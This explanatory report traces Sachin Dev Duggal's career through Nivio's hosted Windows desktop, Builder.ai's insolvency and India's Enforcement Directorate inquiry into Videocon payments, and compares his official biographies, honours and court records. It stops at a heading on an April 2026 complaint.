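# Sachin Dev Duggal's career, from Nivio to Builder.ai

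## Duggal's career in outline, official biographies and honours

Sachin Dev Duggal is a British technology entrepreneur. In 2004 he co-founded Nivio, which sold a hosted desktop, meaning a Windows desktop that runs on a company's servers and is used over the internet. He later co-founded Engineer.ai, a London company that became Builder.ai, on the promise that artificial intelligence would make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund backed it. Duggal had raised more than half a billion dollars by the time the company entered insolvency in May 2025, according to the Financial Times investigation *Inside the collapse of Microsoft-backed UK tech unicorn Builder.ai* (Heal and Smith, 2025).

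Duggal's career drew attention largely because his fortunes reversed so quickly. In January 2024 Builder.ai sponsored celebrity events at Davos and the BBC put him on air as an expert on AI. About a year later he lost his post as chief executive because of investors' suspicions, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Entrepreneur of the Year’ Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025). Heal and Smith reported that investors were coming to think they had backed a business with largely "artificial revenues". In *AI pioneer Sachin Dev Duggal is building a SeKond Brain*, Duggal has since told Austin, a contributor to Rolling Stone UK, that he "built too much, too fast" and that a gap opened between the leadership and what was really going on in operations. In 2023, BusinessCloud reported, India's Enforcement Directorate (ED), which investigates money laundering, named him as a suspect when it applied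 for a warrant in its inquiry into Videocon, a bankrupt electronics and energy group. He denied any wrongdoing and appealed against the warrant.

The main dates are mostly firm. Duggal's first venture, Nivio, began in 2004. Shoto, a photo-sharing app, followed in 2013, and MoneyWeek's *Sachin Dev Duggal's Builder.ai* dates Nivio's collapse to the same year. Engineer.ai began in 2015 or 2016, depending on the source, and was renamed Builder.ai in 2019. Duggal resigned as chief executive in February 2025, although BusinessCloud puts his departure in March, and Manpreet Ratia of the investment firm Jungle Ventures replaced him. Duggal kept the title "chief wizard", according to The National's *Former Builder.ai CEO Sachin Dev Duggal withdrawn from tech conference amid controversy* (2025). Builder.ai's insolvency proceedings started in May. Duggal has since begun work on SeKondBrain, which is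 meant to give teams and their AI tools a shared memory. BusinessCloud counts it as his fourth venture.

Almost everything in circulation about the years before 2004 comes from official biographies, the short accounts of Duggal's career that his companies, conference organisers and award bodies published, usually without a source. These are good evidence of what Duggal and the people promoting him wanted known at a given date, but weak evidence that it happened. The Milken Institute, an American think tank that runs conferences, states below its page *Sachin Dev Duggal* that speakers provide their own biographies and that it does not independently verify them. An award body's own list shows exactly who won what, though not whether the judges had been told the truth. Reporters can check claims with former colleagues and investors, but many news profiles rely on the same biographies. Court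 papers tend to be more exact about dates and sums, although many contain one party's accusations, which only a judgment can settle.

### The years before Nivio

*Duggal*, a blog profile (Narayankar, 2008), is one of the oldest accounts of Duggal's youth and the most colourful. According to the profile, he campaigned for the environment at 12, contributed to a Declaration of Youth Rights before college, founded a company called SMX Corporation at 15 and worked for Deutsche Bank at 17. Duggal told Narayankar that he had the idea for Nivio at the bank, in the 20 minutes before he was due to present some other ideas. The profile may well be publicity, since the blog's address combines Narayankar's name with that of a firm, Blue Lotus Communications. Its tone is also consistent with publicity, as when it compares Duggal to a hunting cheetah.

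The World Economic Forum's *Sachin Duggal*, a more restrained biography from the Nivio years, says he studied Information Systems Engineering with Mandarin and Finance at Imperial College London. It also says he joined Deutsche Bank at 17 "as youngest employee", was chief executive of SMX Corporation and held patents. EY's *Sachin Dev Duggal*, a later profile published for the accounting firm's entrepreneurship award, says he was building PCs at 14 and that by 17 he had built Deutsche Bank an automatic system for currency arbitrage, among the earliest anywhere. The Milken Institute's biography, also later, has nearly the same sentence. An arbitrage system looks for small differences in a currency's price between markets, then buys where it is cheaper and sells where it is more expensive.

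| | World Economic Forum | Narayankar | EY | Milken Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 | – | Environmental campaigner at 12 | Building PCs at 14 | Building PCs at 14 |
| SMX Corporation | Chief executive | Founder at 15 | – | – |
| Deutsche Bank | Joined at 17, youngest employee | Working there at 17 | Trading system by 17 | Trading system by 17 |
| Imperial College | Names the course | – | Still there when he launched Nivio at 21 | Still there when he started Nivio at 21 |
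| UN youth award | Laureate | Nominated | – | – |

The biographies from the Builder.ai years leave out SMX Corporation and describe an invention at Deutsche Bank, where those from the Nivio years describe a job. Both versions of the bank story could be true, because a very young employee could have written a trading program. If Duggal joined the bank at 17 and had the system working by 17, he did both within a year. None of the four biographies names the system or a colleague, gives a date, or quotes Deutsche Bank. They also don't say whether he finished his degree.

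Some of the dates in Duggal's biographies are consistent. MoneyWeek gave his age as 42 in 2025, which makes him about 21 in 2004, as EY and the Milken Institute say, and puts the Deutsche Bank episode around 2000. That consistency doesn't show that the biographies are accurate. The Forum's award list and the Indian trade press support the claims that Nivio existed and that Duggal ran it. The accounts of the PCs, SMX Corporation, the place at Imperial and Deutsche Bank rest on his own word or on texts that probably derive from it. MoneyWeek was similarly cautious, writing that he had a dazzling start "at least according to online biographies". It was blunter about the later claim that he left Nivio when it was worth $100 million, writing that the board had ousted him.

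The biographies also disagree about how Builder.ai began. According to EY, Duggal had trouble finding front-end developers (who build the part of an app that users see) while working on Shoto, wondered how people without an engineering background managed, and founded Builder.ai in 2016 in response. But CogX's *Sachin Dev Duggal*, a conference biography from when the company still traded as Engineer.ai, calls him its co-founder and says he had been bootstrapping it (financing it without outside investors) "since 2012", a year before Shoto. Either the CogX text counts some earlier business as Engineer.ai, or EY's account simplifies what happened.

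### One year's growth in several versions

Duggal's biographies give different figures for Builder.ai's growth in what seems to be the same year. According to EY, the company grew 100% in 2023. The Milken Institute's 2024 biography gives 50% for "last year", while Investopia, an investment conference in the United Arab Emirates, gives "almost 100% last year". Another biography on the Milken Institute site has no growth figure.

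The discrepancies may be innocent, since a company's revenue can grow at a different rate from its customers or orders, and its financial year may not match the calendar year. However, none of these texts specifies what had grown, so readers cannot reconcile them. According to MoneyWeek, Builder.ai's board was worried by 2024 about gaps between reported sales and actual revenue.

In November 2023 Builder.ai said it had grown almost nine times "since beta", meaning since the trial version of its product. The 2025 programme of the RAISE Summit, a technology conference in Paris, included a biography of Duggal with the claim that the company had grown "9x in just three and a half years", which works out at about 87% a year. A company that was about nine times its starting size in late 2023 and kept growing at anything like that rate would have been well past nine times that size by 2025. Somebody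 probably copied an old line into the new biography, and other claims in these biographies may have been reused in the same way.

### The honours

The Forum's biography lists three awards from Duggal's youth: BBC Young Asian Achiever, "Leader of Tomorrow" from the accounting firm PwC, and "UN Global 500 Youth Laureate". Narayankar's biography also lists the first two. Neither biography gives a year for these two or cites an announcement by the BBC or PwC.

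They conflict on the third, since Narayankar wrote only that Duggal "was nominated" for it. The Global 500 was an environmental award of the United Nations Environment Programme. According to the Horizon Solutions Site, an environmental website that worked with the programme, the award went to 719 people and organisations from 1987 to about 2001, in adult and youth categories, and the programme invited nominations from the public. A nomination therefore meant much less than the award. Narayankar's version is more believable, because a writer so keen to praise Duggal had no reason to turn a win into a nomination, but only the award's own roll of honour could settle the question.

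The World Economic Forum's Technology Pioneer award is much better documented, and it went to a company, Nivio. The Forum's *List of Technology Pioneers 2009* names Nivio, with Duggal beneath it as chief executive, and describes the product as the first online Windows desktop. Etsy, Brightcove and Mint.com are on the same list. The Forum announced its choice on 4 December 2008. The text carried by Modern Ghana (2008) sets out conditions that "a company must" meet, and the Forum's *Technology Pioneers 2009* (2008) congratulates "the 34 companies selected".

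Indian coverage at the time correctly named Nivio as the recipient but slightly misstated the scale of the award. siliconindia's *2 Indian firms amongst world's top tech pioneers* (2008) placed Nivio among the world's top 15, but that was the number of companies in the information technology category alone; the list also included eight in biotechnology and eleven in energy. Later biographies credit Duggal and leave out the company. The Milken Institute's biography states that he "was the World Economic Forum Tech Pioneer in 2009", which implies that there was only one. By 2025 the RAISE Summit was calling him a "World Economic Forum Global Innovator", a title that does not appear in the Forum's 2009 list.

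Little evidence supports two further honours. Our AI World's *What Sachin Dev Duggal is and how he is revolutionizing the technology* (2024), a promotional blog post, credits him with "Indian Innovator of the Year by MIT TR35". TR35 was the name of MIT Technology Review's list of 35 innovators under the age of 35, so the phrase confuses a place on a list with an individual prize. The post gives no year for the honour and also counts his attendance at Davos among his accolades. The Milken Institute's biographies list his honours but do not mention MIT. They include "Entrepreneur.com's Serial Entrepreneur of the Year", as does the biography that Duggal attached to his own post about the EY award, but none of them gives a year, a jury or a link to the publication's announcement.

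Builder.ai's standard company notice in 2023 listed several honours for the business and its product: a place among Fast Company's most innovative companies, two titles at the Europas start-up awards, a CogX prize for innovation during the pandemic and a "Visionary" rating from the research firm Gartner.

The EY award was the most prestigious of Duggal's personal honours. On 14 November 2023 the company announced, in *Builder.ai Founder and Chief Wizard Sachin Dev Duggal Named…* (2023), that he was the overall UK winner for that year. An independent panel had chosen him from a shortlist of 24 regional winners, after more than 160 entrepreneurs entered. Lynn Rattigan, the EY partner who sponsored the UK programme, called him "a very deserving overall UK winner" and mentioned the $450 million he had raised.

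As the UK winner, Duggal went on to compete with other national winners for EY's world title. EY calls the group of finalists a class, and its profile of Duggal describes him as the United Kingdom's member of the "EY World Entrepreneur Of The Year Class of 2024". The class of 51 entrepreneurs from 47 countries and territories met in Monaco from 4 to 7 June 2024. On the last day, EY (2024) announced that the winner was Vellayan Subbiah of India, executive vice-chairman of the manufacturer Tube Investments of India and chairman of the finance company Cholamandalam. Calling Duggal "World Entrepreneur of the Year 2024" therefore wrongly credits him with the prize Subbiah won. The RAISE Summit's wording, "EY UK Global Entrepreneur of the Year for 2023", confuses Duggal's national title with the global one.

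EY says that independent judges decided the world title on entrepreneurial spirit, purpose, growth and impact. It does not say what evidence of growth they asked for, or whether anyone compared it with audited accounts. This matters for Duggal, a finalist, because one official page put Builder.ai's growth for 2023 at 100% and another put it at 50%. Nothing shows which figure, if either, the judges saw. EY appears to have made no public comment on the award since Builder.ai failed. Its profile of Duggal was still online in September 2026, sixteen months after the insolvency, and listed him as founder and chief wizard of Builder.ai.

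The RAISE Summit's organisers invited Duggal to speak in July 2025. In an email obtained by The National, they said they had hoped he would shed light on how the company's fortunes had turned. After many people wrote to object, including employees who had lost their jobs, the organisers took him off the programme, citing security concerns and their own lack of "full clarity on the story". Duggal did not respond to The National's requests for comment.

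## Nivio in company statements, news reports and reviews, 2004–2014

Duggal and his friend Saurabh Dhoot founded Nivio in 2004. In *Nivio*, a November 2010 profile in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Rai reported that they hoped to educate 100 million children through cheap computing and knew they needed to make a profit to do it. Dhoot was then also a director of the Videocon Group. Its chairman, Venugopal Dhoot, was his uncle, according to MediaNama (2012), an Indian site that covers digital business.

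Nivio began as an offshoot of a Swiss company, SMX iNet Global Services, later renamed nHoldings SA. Neowin's *Nivio betas hosted Windows* credited Duggal with founding SMX, so a business with that name existed by 2007, though this doesn't confirm that he had started one at 15. Nivio called itself "Gurgaon-based", after the business city outside Delhi, in a release about its American trial, but issued its 2012 funding announcement from Palo Alto, California, and Le Mont-sur-Lausanne, Switzerland.

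The founders wanted to spare people the trouble of owning a PC. In 2007 Duggal listed the problems for ITPro's *Web operating systems*: lost data, security threats, incompatible programs, and outdated hardware and software. Google was tackling some of them with online applications such as Google Docs. Duggal thought that approach "myopic" and wanted to move the whole desktop to a central place. Nivio chose Windows because it estimated that 96% of the population used it, according to Softpedia's *Windows Vista and XP Hosted and Available Online*.

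By 2010 the founders were arguing for Nivio largely on price. Dhoot told Rai that a terminal costing less than Rs 5,000 could replace a PC costing Rs 20,000 to 25,000, because the storage, operating system, programs and data would all be on Nivio's servers.

### How the hosted desktop worked

Users logged in to Nivio through a web browser, which ran a small program that displayed a remote Windows session. McNevin reported in *Your XP Desktop in Any Browser?* (2007) that this program was then a Java applet or an ActiveX control. It connected to data centres in Switzerland and New Delhi, where Nivio ran Windows Server 2003 and VMware, software that lets one physical computer act as several.

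Duggal told ITPro that Nivio divided its machines into groups called grids. One held the data, another served the desktops, and two more supported the applications and the back office. When users logged in, they reached a desktop grid, which assembled the desktop from a stored profile.

From then on, Windows and all the user's programs ran in the data centre. The servers sent a picture of the screen to the user's device, which sent back keystrokes and mouse movements. This let a Mac, a Linux machine or an old PC show Microsoft Word even if it could not run the program itself. Users could also synchronise files with their own computers and print on a local printer. They rented paid programs by the day, the month or longer, according to ITPro's *AMD invests in virtual desktop*. They did not have to download these programs, because Nivio only had to switch on their access.

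Most competing "web desktops" worked differently from Nivio. Sapotek's Desktoptwo and G.ho.st did not run Windows. They used Flash, a browser add-on, to display something like a desktop, and Desktoptwo relied on the user's own machine for processing. Nivio could offer ordinary Windows programs, but it needed the internet connection to respond to every click.

Latency, the time a signal takes to travel, was a bigger difficulty than the amount of data a connection could carry. A typed letter appeared on the screen only after the keystroke had reached the data centre and a new picture had come back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the round trip between a user in London and a desktop in New Delhi, some 6,700 kilometres away, would take at least 67 milliseconds. If the desktop were in Geneva, the minimum would be under ten. Real networks add to these delays,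 and mobile networks of the time added a great deal. Nivio claimed that 128 kilobits per second was enough, but it admitted to iTnews (*Nivio tests virtual Windows desktop*) that the high latency of GPRS and 3G connections could cause problems.

Nivio's remedy was to move a travelling user's data to the nearer data centre. Duggal also hoped to open others with partners in Korea, the Philippines and the United States. This would shorten the distance the data travelled but would not speed up a slow mobile link at the user's end.

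Nivio also needed Microsoft's permission. An ordinary Windows or Office licence does not allow the buyer to rent the software to the public. Microsoft's Service Provider License Agreement allows hosting companies to do this for monthly fees. Microsoft had "worked extensively" with Nivio on licensing by 2007, according to ITPro. Licensing mattered in 2012, when a competitor, OnLive, got into a dispute over its right to offer Windows 7. Engadget's *Nivio brings the Windows desktop to your iPad and Galaxy Nexus* contrasted OnLive with the "proudly licensed" Nivio, whose desktop looked like Windows 7 but ran on Windows Server 2008 R2.

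### Products and prices

Nivio opened a free public trial of its Windows XP service in May 2007. iTnews reported that the standard package would cost £7.99 after the trial and include 5 gigabytes of storage, backup, and protection against viruses and spam. McNevin reported a monthly price of about $19, or $11.50 for students, evidently in Australian dollars. By August the expected prices were US$12.99 and US$7.99, according to TechSpot's *AMD teams up with hosted desktop firm Nivio*.

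It is unclear when the trial ended. ITPro reported that the main launch had taken place in India in June 2007. But at the end of August, The Register's *AMD coughs up wad of cash for virtual desktop project* (2007) still described the Indian and British launches as upcoming, with no official date. More than three years later, Rai wrote about a "beta version" and was waiting for "the actual rollout". Nivio may have sold subscriptions while still calling the product a beta.

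In India the service was much cheaper. Computerwoche's *Online Storage Solutions Launched by Nivio* listed the full desktop at Rs 208.5 (about £3) a month and a storage-only version for free. By about late 2010 the price started at Rs 250 after a free first month, Nivio told Sharma (*Nivio worlds first windows based online desktop*). The company was also testing two devices that ran its own version of Linux and connected to the Windows service. Rai gave their prices as under Rs 5,000 for the Cloud PC and under Rs 14,000 for the Cloud Book, a notebook.

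Dhoot's price comparison left out the rent for the basic desktop, which was Rs 250 a month. The saving of at least Rs 15,000 on a PC would cover five years of that rent, but customers also had to pay for rented programs and for a broadband connection good enough to work on all day.

Nivio launched in the United States at the Macworld trade show in early 2012. Engadget reported that it charged $5 a month for ten hours of use and $15 for unlimited use, with student prices starting at $2 for ten hours. Users got 10 gigabytes of storage and paid only for the months they used the service.

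In December 2012 the company turned to small firms with Nivio for Business. Hernandez reported in *Nivio Launches All-in-One User IT Platform for SMBs* (2012) that it combined Windows desktops with a shared file server and a control panel for adding staff and software, with prices starting at $35 per person per month. McCallion, in *Nivio brings virtual Windows desktop to any device*, reported that the product was for businesses and public bodies with 30 users or fewer. An office with 30 users would have paid at least $12,600 a year. Stuart Collingwood, Nivio's president for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told McCallion that no other company offered small businesses a complete service of this kind worldwide. McCallion's article contains no product test or customer comment.

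### What reviewers found

Mat Smith of Engadget tried Nivio on an iPad 2 and a Galaxy Nexus phone while Nivio's makers were in London in 2012. Word looked much as it did on a PC, and the device's own keyboard worked with it. Web browsing and file transfers were far faster than Smith's 3G connection would have allowed, because the pages and files moved to and from Nivio's servers and only the picture had to reach the device.

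Smith also found that the on-screen mouse pointer took some getting used to, the desktop was locked down, and the service seemed to work best with a physical keyboard. Photoshop was missing, although Dhoot had told Rai in 2010 that users could rent it.

James Kendrick's review for the technology news site ZDNet appeared in April 2012, and MacSurfer's *nivio* reproduces its text. Kendrick used the service through a browser and an iPad app. Word, Excel and PowerPoint ran smoothly, files synchronised at once, and a Bluetooth keyboard worked without trouble. He particularly liked the app store, which made programs available immediately and set Nivio apart from OnLive. His main complaint was that Google's Chrome browser crashed every time he tried it. He also wrote that web access was "not very fast", whereas Smith had been impressed by it. Smith was comparing it with a 3G phone connection, and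 Kendrick may have had a faster one in mind.

Both reviewers thought the product worked and was worth trying. Nivio had a real service that outsiders could use, which matters given what later happened to Duggal's companies. But Smith's test was brief and Kendrick's was of a beta, so neither could tell whether the service could handle thousands of paying customers. Smith wrote that Nivio was still working through a backlog of users to avoid overloading its servers.

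### Investors and targets

The chip maker AMD put an undisclosed sum into Nivio's research in August 2007. Giuseppe Amato, an AMD sales and marketing director, told The Register that Nivio's plan to launch in India was "definitely a draw", since AMD wanted to spread internet access in emerging markets. AMD was also a supplier to Nivio, whose virtual PCs ran on AMD servers, according to Neowin's *AMD Teams up with Virtual Desktop Pioneer*. The investment suggests that an established company took the technology seriously, but it is not evidence of Nivio's value.

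In February 2012, Nivio (2012) said it had secured $21 million from Videocon and its group companies, and from AEC Partners, a private equity firm in Kansas City. The company did not publish the size of each investor's stake. Duggal said the round had brought "7x returns to some of our angels", meaning early private investors. If they received cash for their shares, some of the $21 million may have gone to them rather than to the business.

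Nivio's announcement did not mention that Videocon's chairman, Venugopal Dhoot, was Saurabh Dhoot's uncle. MediaNama added this to its story after another site, Pluggd.in, pointed it out. MediaNama was also unsure what Videocon, which made mobile phones and sold satellite television, would gain from the deal. In SiliconIndia's *Sachin Founded nivio Grabs $21 Million Funding*, Venugopal Dhoot said that consumer electronics and computing were changing together and that Nivio would bring strategic benefits to Videocon's existing products.

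Duggal told SiliconIndia that Nivio, which had 120 employees, was aiming for a valuation of $3 billion "in three years, by October 2014", and expected to get there sooner. Even from a starting valuation of $100 million, its value would have had to more than triple every year. The company's target for India was 50,000 desktop users and a million storage customers. In 2010 the founders had claimed over 200,000 subscribers to the beta. Many of them had probably signed up for a free trial and stopped using it, since the Indian target would otherwise look oddly low. Nivio published no revenue figures with its funding announcement, and MoneyWeek later reported that the company always struggled to make a profit.

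### The $100 million claim

According to CogX's biography of Duggal, he took Nivio "to $100m in value before exiting". NOAH Conference's *A fireside chat with Sachin Dev Duggal* (2019) uses nearly the same words, and EY says he left "when it was worth US$100m". Other writers described a sale. Business Today's *Custom software built on assembly line* (2018) reported that "the proceeds from the Nivio sale" had gone into Engineer.ai. The Weekend Leader's *The Remarkable Journey of a Self-Made Billionaire and the Mastermind behind Builder.ai*, a flattering profile, described him as "reportedly selling Nivio for a whopping $100 million".

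A sale of the whole company for that sum is very hard to reconcile with Builder.ai's own account. When the Indian news site Inc42 asked about Nivio, Builder.ai replied, in *Responses To Inc42 From Builder.AI About ED Probe*, that Nivio was no longer active, that its shareholders had not recovered any of their capital, and that Duggal was a minority shareholder. He could still have sold some of his own shares to another investor before Nivio ceased activity, which would explain the "proceeds" that Business Today mentioned. However, Builder.ai did not mention such a sale in its answers, and it described a bank credit line as part of Engineer.ai's early funding.

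Duggal seems to have stopped running Nivio during 2012. He was its "chief wizard" in February, but a company announcement that Jacob published in December, in *Nivio All-in-One Business Platform Revolutionizes IT for SMBs* (2012), quoted Frank Houghton as chief executive. This fits MoneyWeek's report that the board ousted Duggal, though the change alone does not show who wanted it. SiliconIndia's trade listing, *Nivio Building Your Office in the Cloud* (2013), still named Duggal as chief executive and described Nivio as a going concern. It reads like recycled company text and has no news of the business, so the December announcement is better evidence.

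The accounts of the Swiss parent, nHoldings SA, showed its investments in Nivio as fully written off in the year to 31 March 2013, according to an ED statement reported in Lokmat Times' *ED files supplementary chargesheet against UK Citizen Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026). A full write-off means that a company no longer expects to recover anything from an investment. The ED is Duggal's accuser, but anyone with the accounts could check this entry. The write-off also fits Builder.ai's statement that shareholders got nothing back.

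Sources give different dates for Nivio's closure. MoneyWeek dates the collapse to 2013, while *When Hype Outpaces Scrutiny*, a blog post by the background-check firm Intelligo, dates the company's dissolution to 2015. Both could be right, because a company can stop trading long before it is legally dissolved, and the Nivio group included several companies.

None of this rules out a $100 million valuation in early 2012. Investors usually value a start-up by multiplying the share price in its latest funding round by the total number of shares. Paying $21 million for 21% of Nivio would have valued the company at $100 million, while paying the same amount for 30% would have valued it at $70 million. Builder.ai said only that Videocon held a minority stake.

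A valuation of this kind would reflect only what the latest investors agreed to pay for part of the company, so it would not show that anyone would have paid $100 million for all of it, that Nivio was profitable, or that Duggal received any money when he left. It would also be weaker evidence than usual because one of the main investors had a family connection to a founder. The ED alleges that Videocon bought shares in the Swiss parent in 2011 at a heavily inflated valuation. Builder.ai replied that Videocon received a discount of about 6%.

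The biographies may therefore be repeating a real figure from a funding round. But that figure would describe Nivio when Duggal left only if it was still accurate in late 2012, months before the end of the financial year in which the parent wrote its investment down to zero.

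## Videocon's money in Nivio: court records and Duggal's answers

Videocon began paying money to Nivio more than three years before the February 2012 funding announcement, and those payments are now a small part of a criminal case. The ED alleges that Videocon's owners diverted about $2.03 billion of bank-backed credit meant for oil and gas projects in Mozambique, Brazil and Indonesia, according to ThePrint's *ED chargesheets UK national in probe against Videocon Group* (2026). The agency has examined Videocon's dealings with Nivio to see whether some of that money passed through Duggal's companies.

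The fullest public record of the payments is a Delhi High Court judgment about an arrest warrant, *Sachin Dev Duggal versus Directorate of Enforcement* (Sharma, 2025). Justice Sharma set out the ED's case but did not test its figures. In its 2024 *Responses To Inc42 From Builder.AI About ED Probe*, Builder.ai accepted the broad outline and mostly disputed what the payments were for.

### The transactions

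The table gives amounts in crore (one crore is ten million rupees). "Nivio India" is the Nivio group's Indian subsidiary. Jupitor and Global EPC Ventures were overseas companies of the Videocon group.

| Date | Transaction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| December 2008 to January 2011 | Videocon companies pay Nivio India | Rs 18.45 crore |
| 24 May 2011 | Videocon Industries and Nivio India sign a loan agreement | Rs 17.32 crore ($3,789,900) |
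| 25 May 2011 | Jupitor agrees to buy shares in nHoldings SA, Nivio's Swiss parent | CHF 3,789,900 |
| 23 October 2011 | Duggal signs an agreement to lend money to Jupitor | $2.5 million |
| October 2011 to January 2012 | Nivio India returns money to Videocon Industries, without interest | Rs 17.10 crore |
| 23 November 2011 | Global EPC Ventures pays nHoldings SA | $1,952,964 |
| October 2012 to July 2014 | Jupitor and Global EPC Ventures pay Duggal | About $2 million, by Builder.ai's account |

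Duggal signed the loan agreement for Nivio India, and P.N. Dhoot signed it for Videocon. The ED's application for a warrant, which Inc42 quoted in its questions to Builder.ai, identifies P.N. Dhoot as Saurabh Dhoot's father. Lawyers for Builder.ai and Duggal have since played down Saurabh Dhoot's part in Nivio, saying that Duggal founded the parent company without Dhoot, who received the title of co-founder in about 2007 or 2008, according to Inc42's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Cofounders Booked In Two Separate Criminal Cases*. Even by their account, Saurabh Dhoot probably had the title when Videocon made its first payment.

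Nivio India returned about Rs 1.34 crore less than the Videocon companies had paid it, and about Rs 22 lakh (Rs 2.2 million) less than the amount in the loan agreement. Builder.ai said the loan was roughly Rs 17 crore and that Nivio had repaid all of it. Some of the Videocon payments may have been for something other than the loan, but neither side has explained the difference.

The Videocon money in these records is also far less than the $21 million Nivio said it had secured from Videocon and AEC Partners. AEC may have supplied most of the $21 million, or the ED may have listed only the payments it found suspicious.

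### Two accounts of the same payments

The ED sees these payments as siphoning. Videocon lent money for more than two years without a written agreement, charged no interest, and then signed a contract that the ED calls an afterthought. The $1.95 million that reached nHoldings in November 2011 came from Videocon Industries through four other Videocon companies. Passing money through a chain of companies, which investigators call layering, can hide where it came from.

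The ED's description of Duggal's role has changed. In 2023 it suspected a circular arrangement in which Videocon gave money to Duggal's companies in India while he or his companies sent matching sums to Videocon's companies abroad. By 2026 it called him "the key beneficiary" of the scheme and alleged that $3.7 million had gone to nHoldings and to him personally between 2011 and 2014, according to Laffaz's *India’s ED Files Criminal Complaint Against Builder.ai Founder Sachin Dev Duggal* (2026). Laffaz describes this as "a further" $3.7 million on top of the share purchase, but it more likely includes the money paid for the shares, since the November 2011 transfer and the later payments to Duggal total nearly $4 million.

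Builder.ai said that Videocon was converting its loan into shares on the advice of counsel. The loan was to Nivio India, but the shares were in its Swiss parent, nHoldings, so the conversion took several steps. New money had to go into nHoldings as payment for shares, then to Nivio India, and then back to Videocon Industries as repayment of the loan.

According to Builder.ai's answers, Videocon did not want to put in all the new money itself, so Duggal lent it about $2 million, which he paid straight into the nHoldings account for new share capital. Jupitor was the borrower on paper but never received the cash. The payments Duggal received from 2012 to 2014 were Videocon's repayments of this loan.

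The amounts broadly fit this account. Duggal's $2 million and Videocon's $1.95 million add up to slightly more than the $3.79 million loan. The figure 3,789,900 also appears in both of the May 2011 agreements, in dollars for the loan and in francs for the shares. These were different amounts, because a franc was worth more than a dollar then, so somebody seems to have copied the number from one contract to the other. That suggests that the share purchase was meant to replace the loan, as Builder.ai said, and that the parties drew up the loan agreement with the share purchase in mind, which is close to what the ED means by an afterthought.

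Venugopal Dhoot's lawyer backed Duggal on one point, saying neither he nor his Indian companies had ever sent money to a Videocon company outside India, Inc42 reported. But Dhoot is himself accused in the main case and has his own reasons to deny a circular scheme.

If Builder.ai is right, Videocon Industries recovered its loan, Duggal recovered his, and Nivio India no longer owed the money. Videocon's overseas companies had spent about $4 million on shares that became worthless. This result is consistent with both a genuine conversion of debt into shares in a company that later failed and a plan to shift a bad loan abroad.

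The most useful missing document is probably nHoldings' account statement from the Swiss bank UBS, which should show whether Duggal's $2 million arrived and where it went next. The ED says Duggal did not provide the statement, and Justice Sharma recorded that without it the agency had not confirmed what happened to the money after it reached nHoldings. Builder.ai said Duggal had supplied more than 3,000 pages, including the signed loan agreement with Jupitor.

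### Was the price inflated?

The ED has questioned the share price on two grounds. Its earlier concern was that Jupitor paid CHF 563.55 a share, about 5.6% less than the CHF 597.28 mentioned in nHoldings' 2010 accounts, though it said only that the difference needed checking. By 2026 it was alleging that the valuation was heavily inflated for a loss-making company. Both could be true, since the slightly lower price Jupitor paid could still have been inflated.

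Builder.ai said that the discount took the place of interest on the loan. Jupitor's money would have bought about 6,725 shares, so the total discount was worth about CHF 227,000. For the oldest part of the loan, outstanding for 29 months, that equals less than 3% a year, well below what Indian banks were charging companies. Videocon also received this interest in shares, so its value depended on theirs.

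None of this shows whether either price was fair. The higher one came from the company's own accounts, and start-ups often sell shares at high prices while they are losing money. The price per share that AEC Partners paid in the round announced nine months later would be a better test, but it is not public. Published reports of the ED's complaint also don't give a valuation that the agency would consider fair.

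### Did the loans come before the bank credit?

Duggal's main defence is that the bank loans to Videocon under investigation came too late to have paid for Nivio. In a joint statement with Builder.ai, *Builder.ai-Clarification-10.04.2024* (2024), he said that his companies had repaid Videocon by January 2012 and that the banks made the loans from April 2012.

This is a good answer for the credit that a group of banks led by the State Bank of India provided from 2012. But the ED alleges that Videocon was diverting money from July 2009, when Jupitor began to borrow abroad against standby letters of credit, in which Indian banks promised to pay if it did not. Jupitor is the company that agreed to buy the nHoldings shares. The ED also says that the 2012 credit refinanced older borrowing, including a $400 million facility from Standard Chartered.

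The dates do not fully support the ED's case either. Videocon first paid Nivio India in December 2008, about seven months before the alleged diversion began. The judgment does not state how much Videocon had paid by July 2009, or link any particular bank loan to a particular payment to Nivio.

The defence does not account for the payments Videocon's companies were still making to Duggal in 2014, long after April 2012. If those payments repaid a real loan, he was getting his own money back. Even then, the payments could have come from diverted credit, though that alone would not show that he knew it.

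### Witness or suspect

The ED first summoned Duggal on 5 January 2022. The summons came back from one address, and the agency then had it delivered by hand to his company's office in Gurugram. Duggal emailed to ask for two more weeks, and the agency agreed. On the new date, 10 February, he wrote that he was a British citizen and asked the agency to make a formal request through due process. A week later the ED sent a summons through the treaty under which India and the United Kingdom help each other with criminal investigations. Duggal sent documents by email in November and December and offered to appear by video, but he did not attend in person.

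The ED then asked a special court in Mumbai for a non-bailable warrant, an arrest warrant under which only a court can grant bail. Its officer told the judge that Duggal was a witness. The court refused the request on 3 February 2023. It said that the usual remedy against a witness who ignores a summons was a separate complaint for non-attendance, and that Delhi appeared to be the proper place for the case. Builder.ai later mentioned only the first reason, while the ED relied on the second.

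Four days later the ED applied to a special court in Delhi, this time calling Duggal a suspect. The court issued the warrant on 10 February and in June declined to cancel it. Inc42 wrongly reported that the Delhi High Court, where Duggal was challenging the warrant, had approved it.

The change of label became a public dispute in March 2024, after the Financial Times reported it. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Builder.ai's general counsel, Vinyarsh, called the article false and defamatory and insisted that Duggal was only a witness. Vinyarsh wrote that no filing on the alleged misconduct named Duggal as a suspect, but conceded that the authorities had "casually labeled him" one in filings about the summons. The ED's application did call him a suspect, but Builder.ai was right that he was not yet an accused, and this later decided the case over the warrant.

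On 19 December 2025 Justice Sharma cancelled the warrant. Section 73 of India's Code of Criminal Procedure allows a court to issue a warrant against an escaped convict, a proclaimed offender (someone a court has formally declared a fugitive), or a person accused of a non-bailable offence who is evading arrest. Sharma ruled that Duggal was none of these and that calling him a suspect did not make him an accused. The ED objected that this would leave courts unable to issue warrants against people who avoided its inquiries before it formally accused them. Sharma replied that courts could still do so if the agency presented the person as an accused who was evading arrest. The ED had described Duggal as a witness in its treaty request.

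Sharma did not decide whether the ED had served the summonses properly or whether Duggal had deliberately avoided them, and said that nothing in the ruling was an opinion on the merits. The ED could still pursue him for ignoring a summons, an offence punishable by up to a month in prison, a fine of up to 500 rupees, or both.

### The complaint of April 2026

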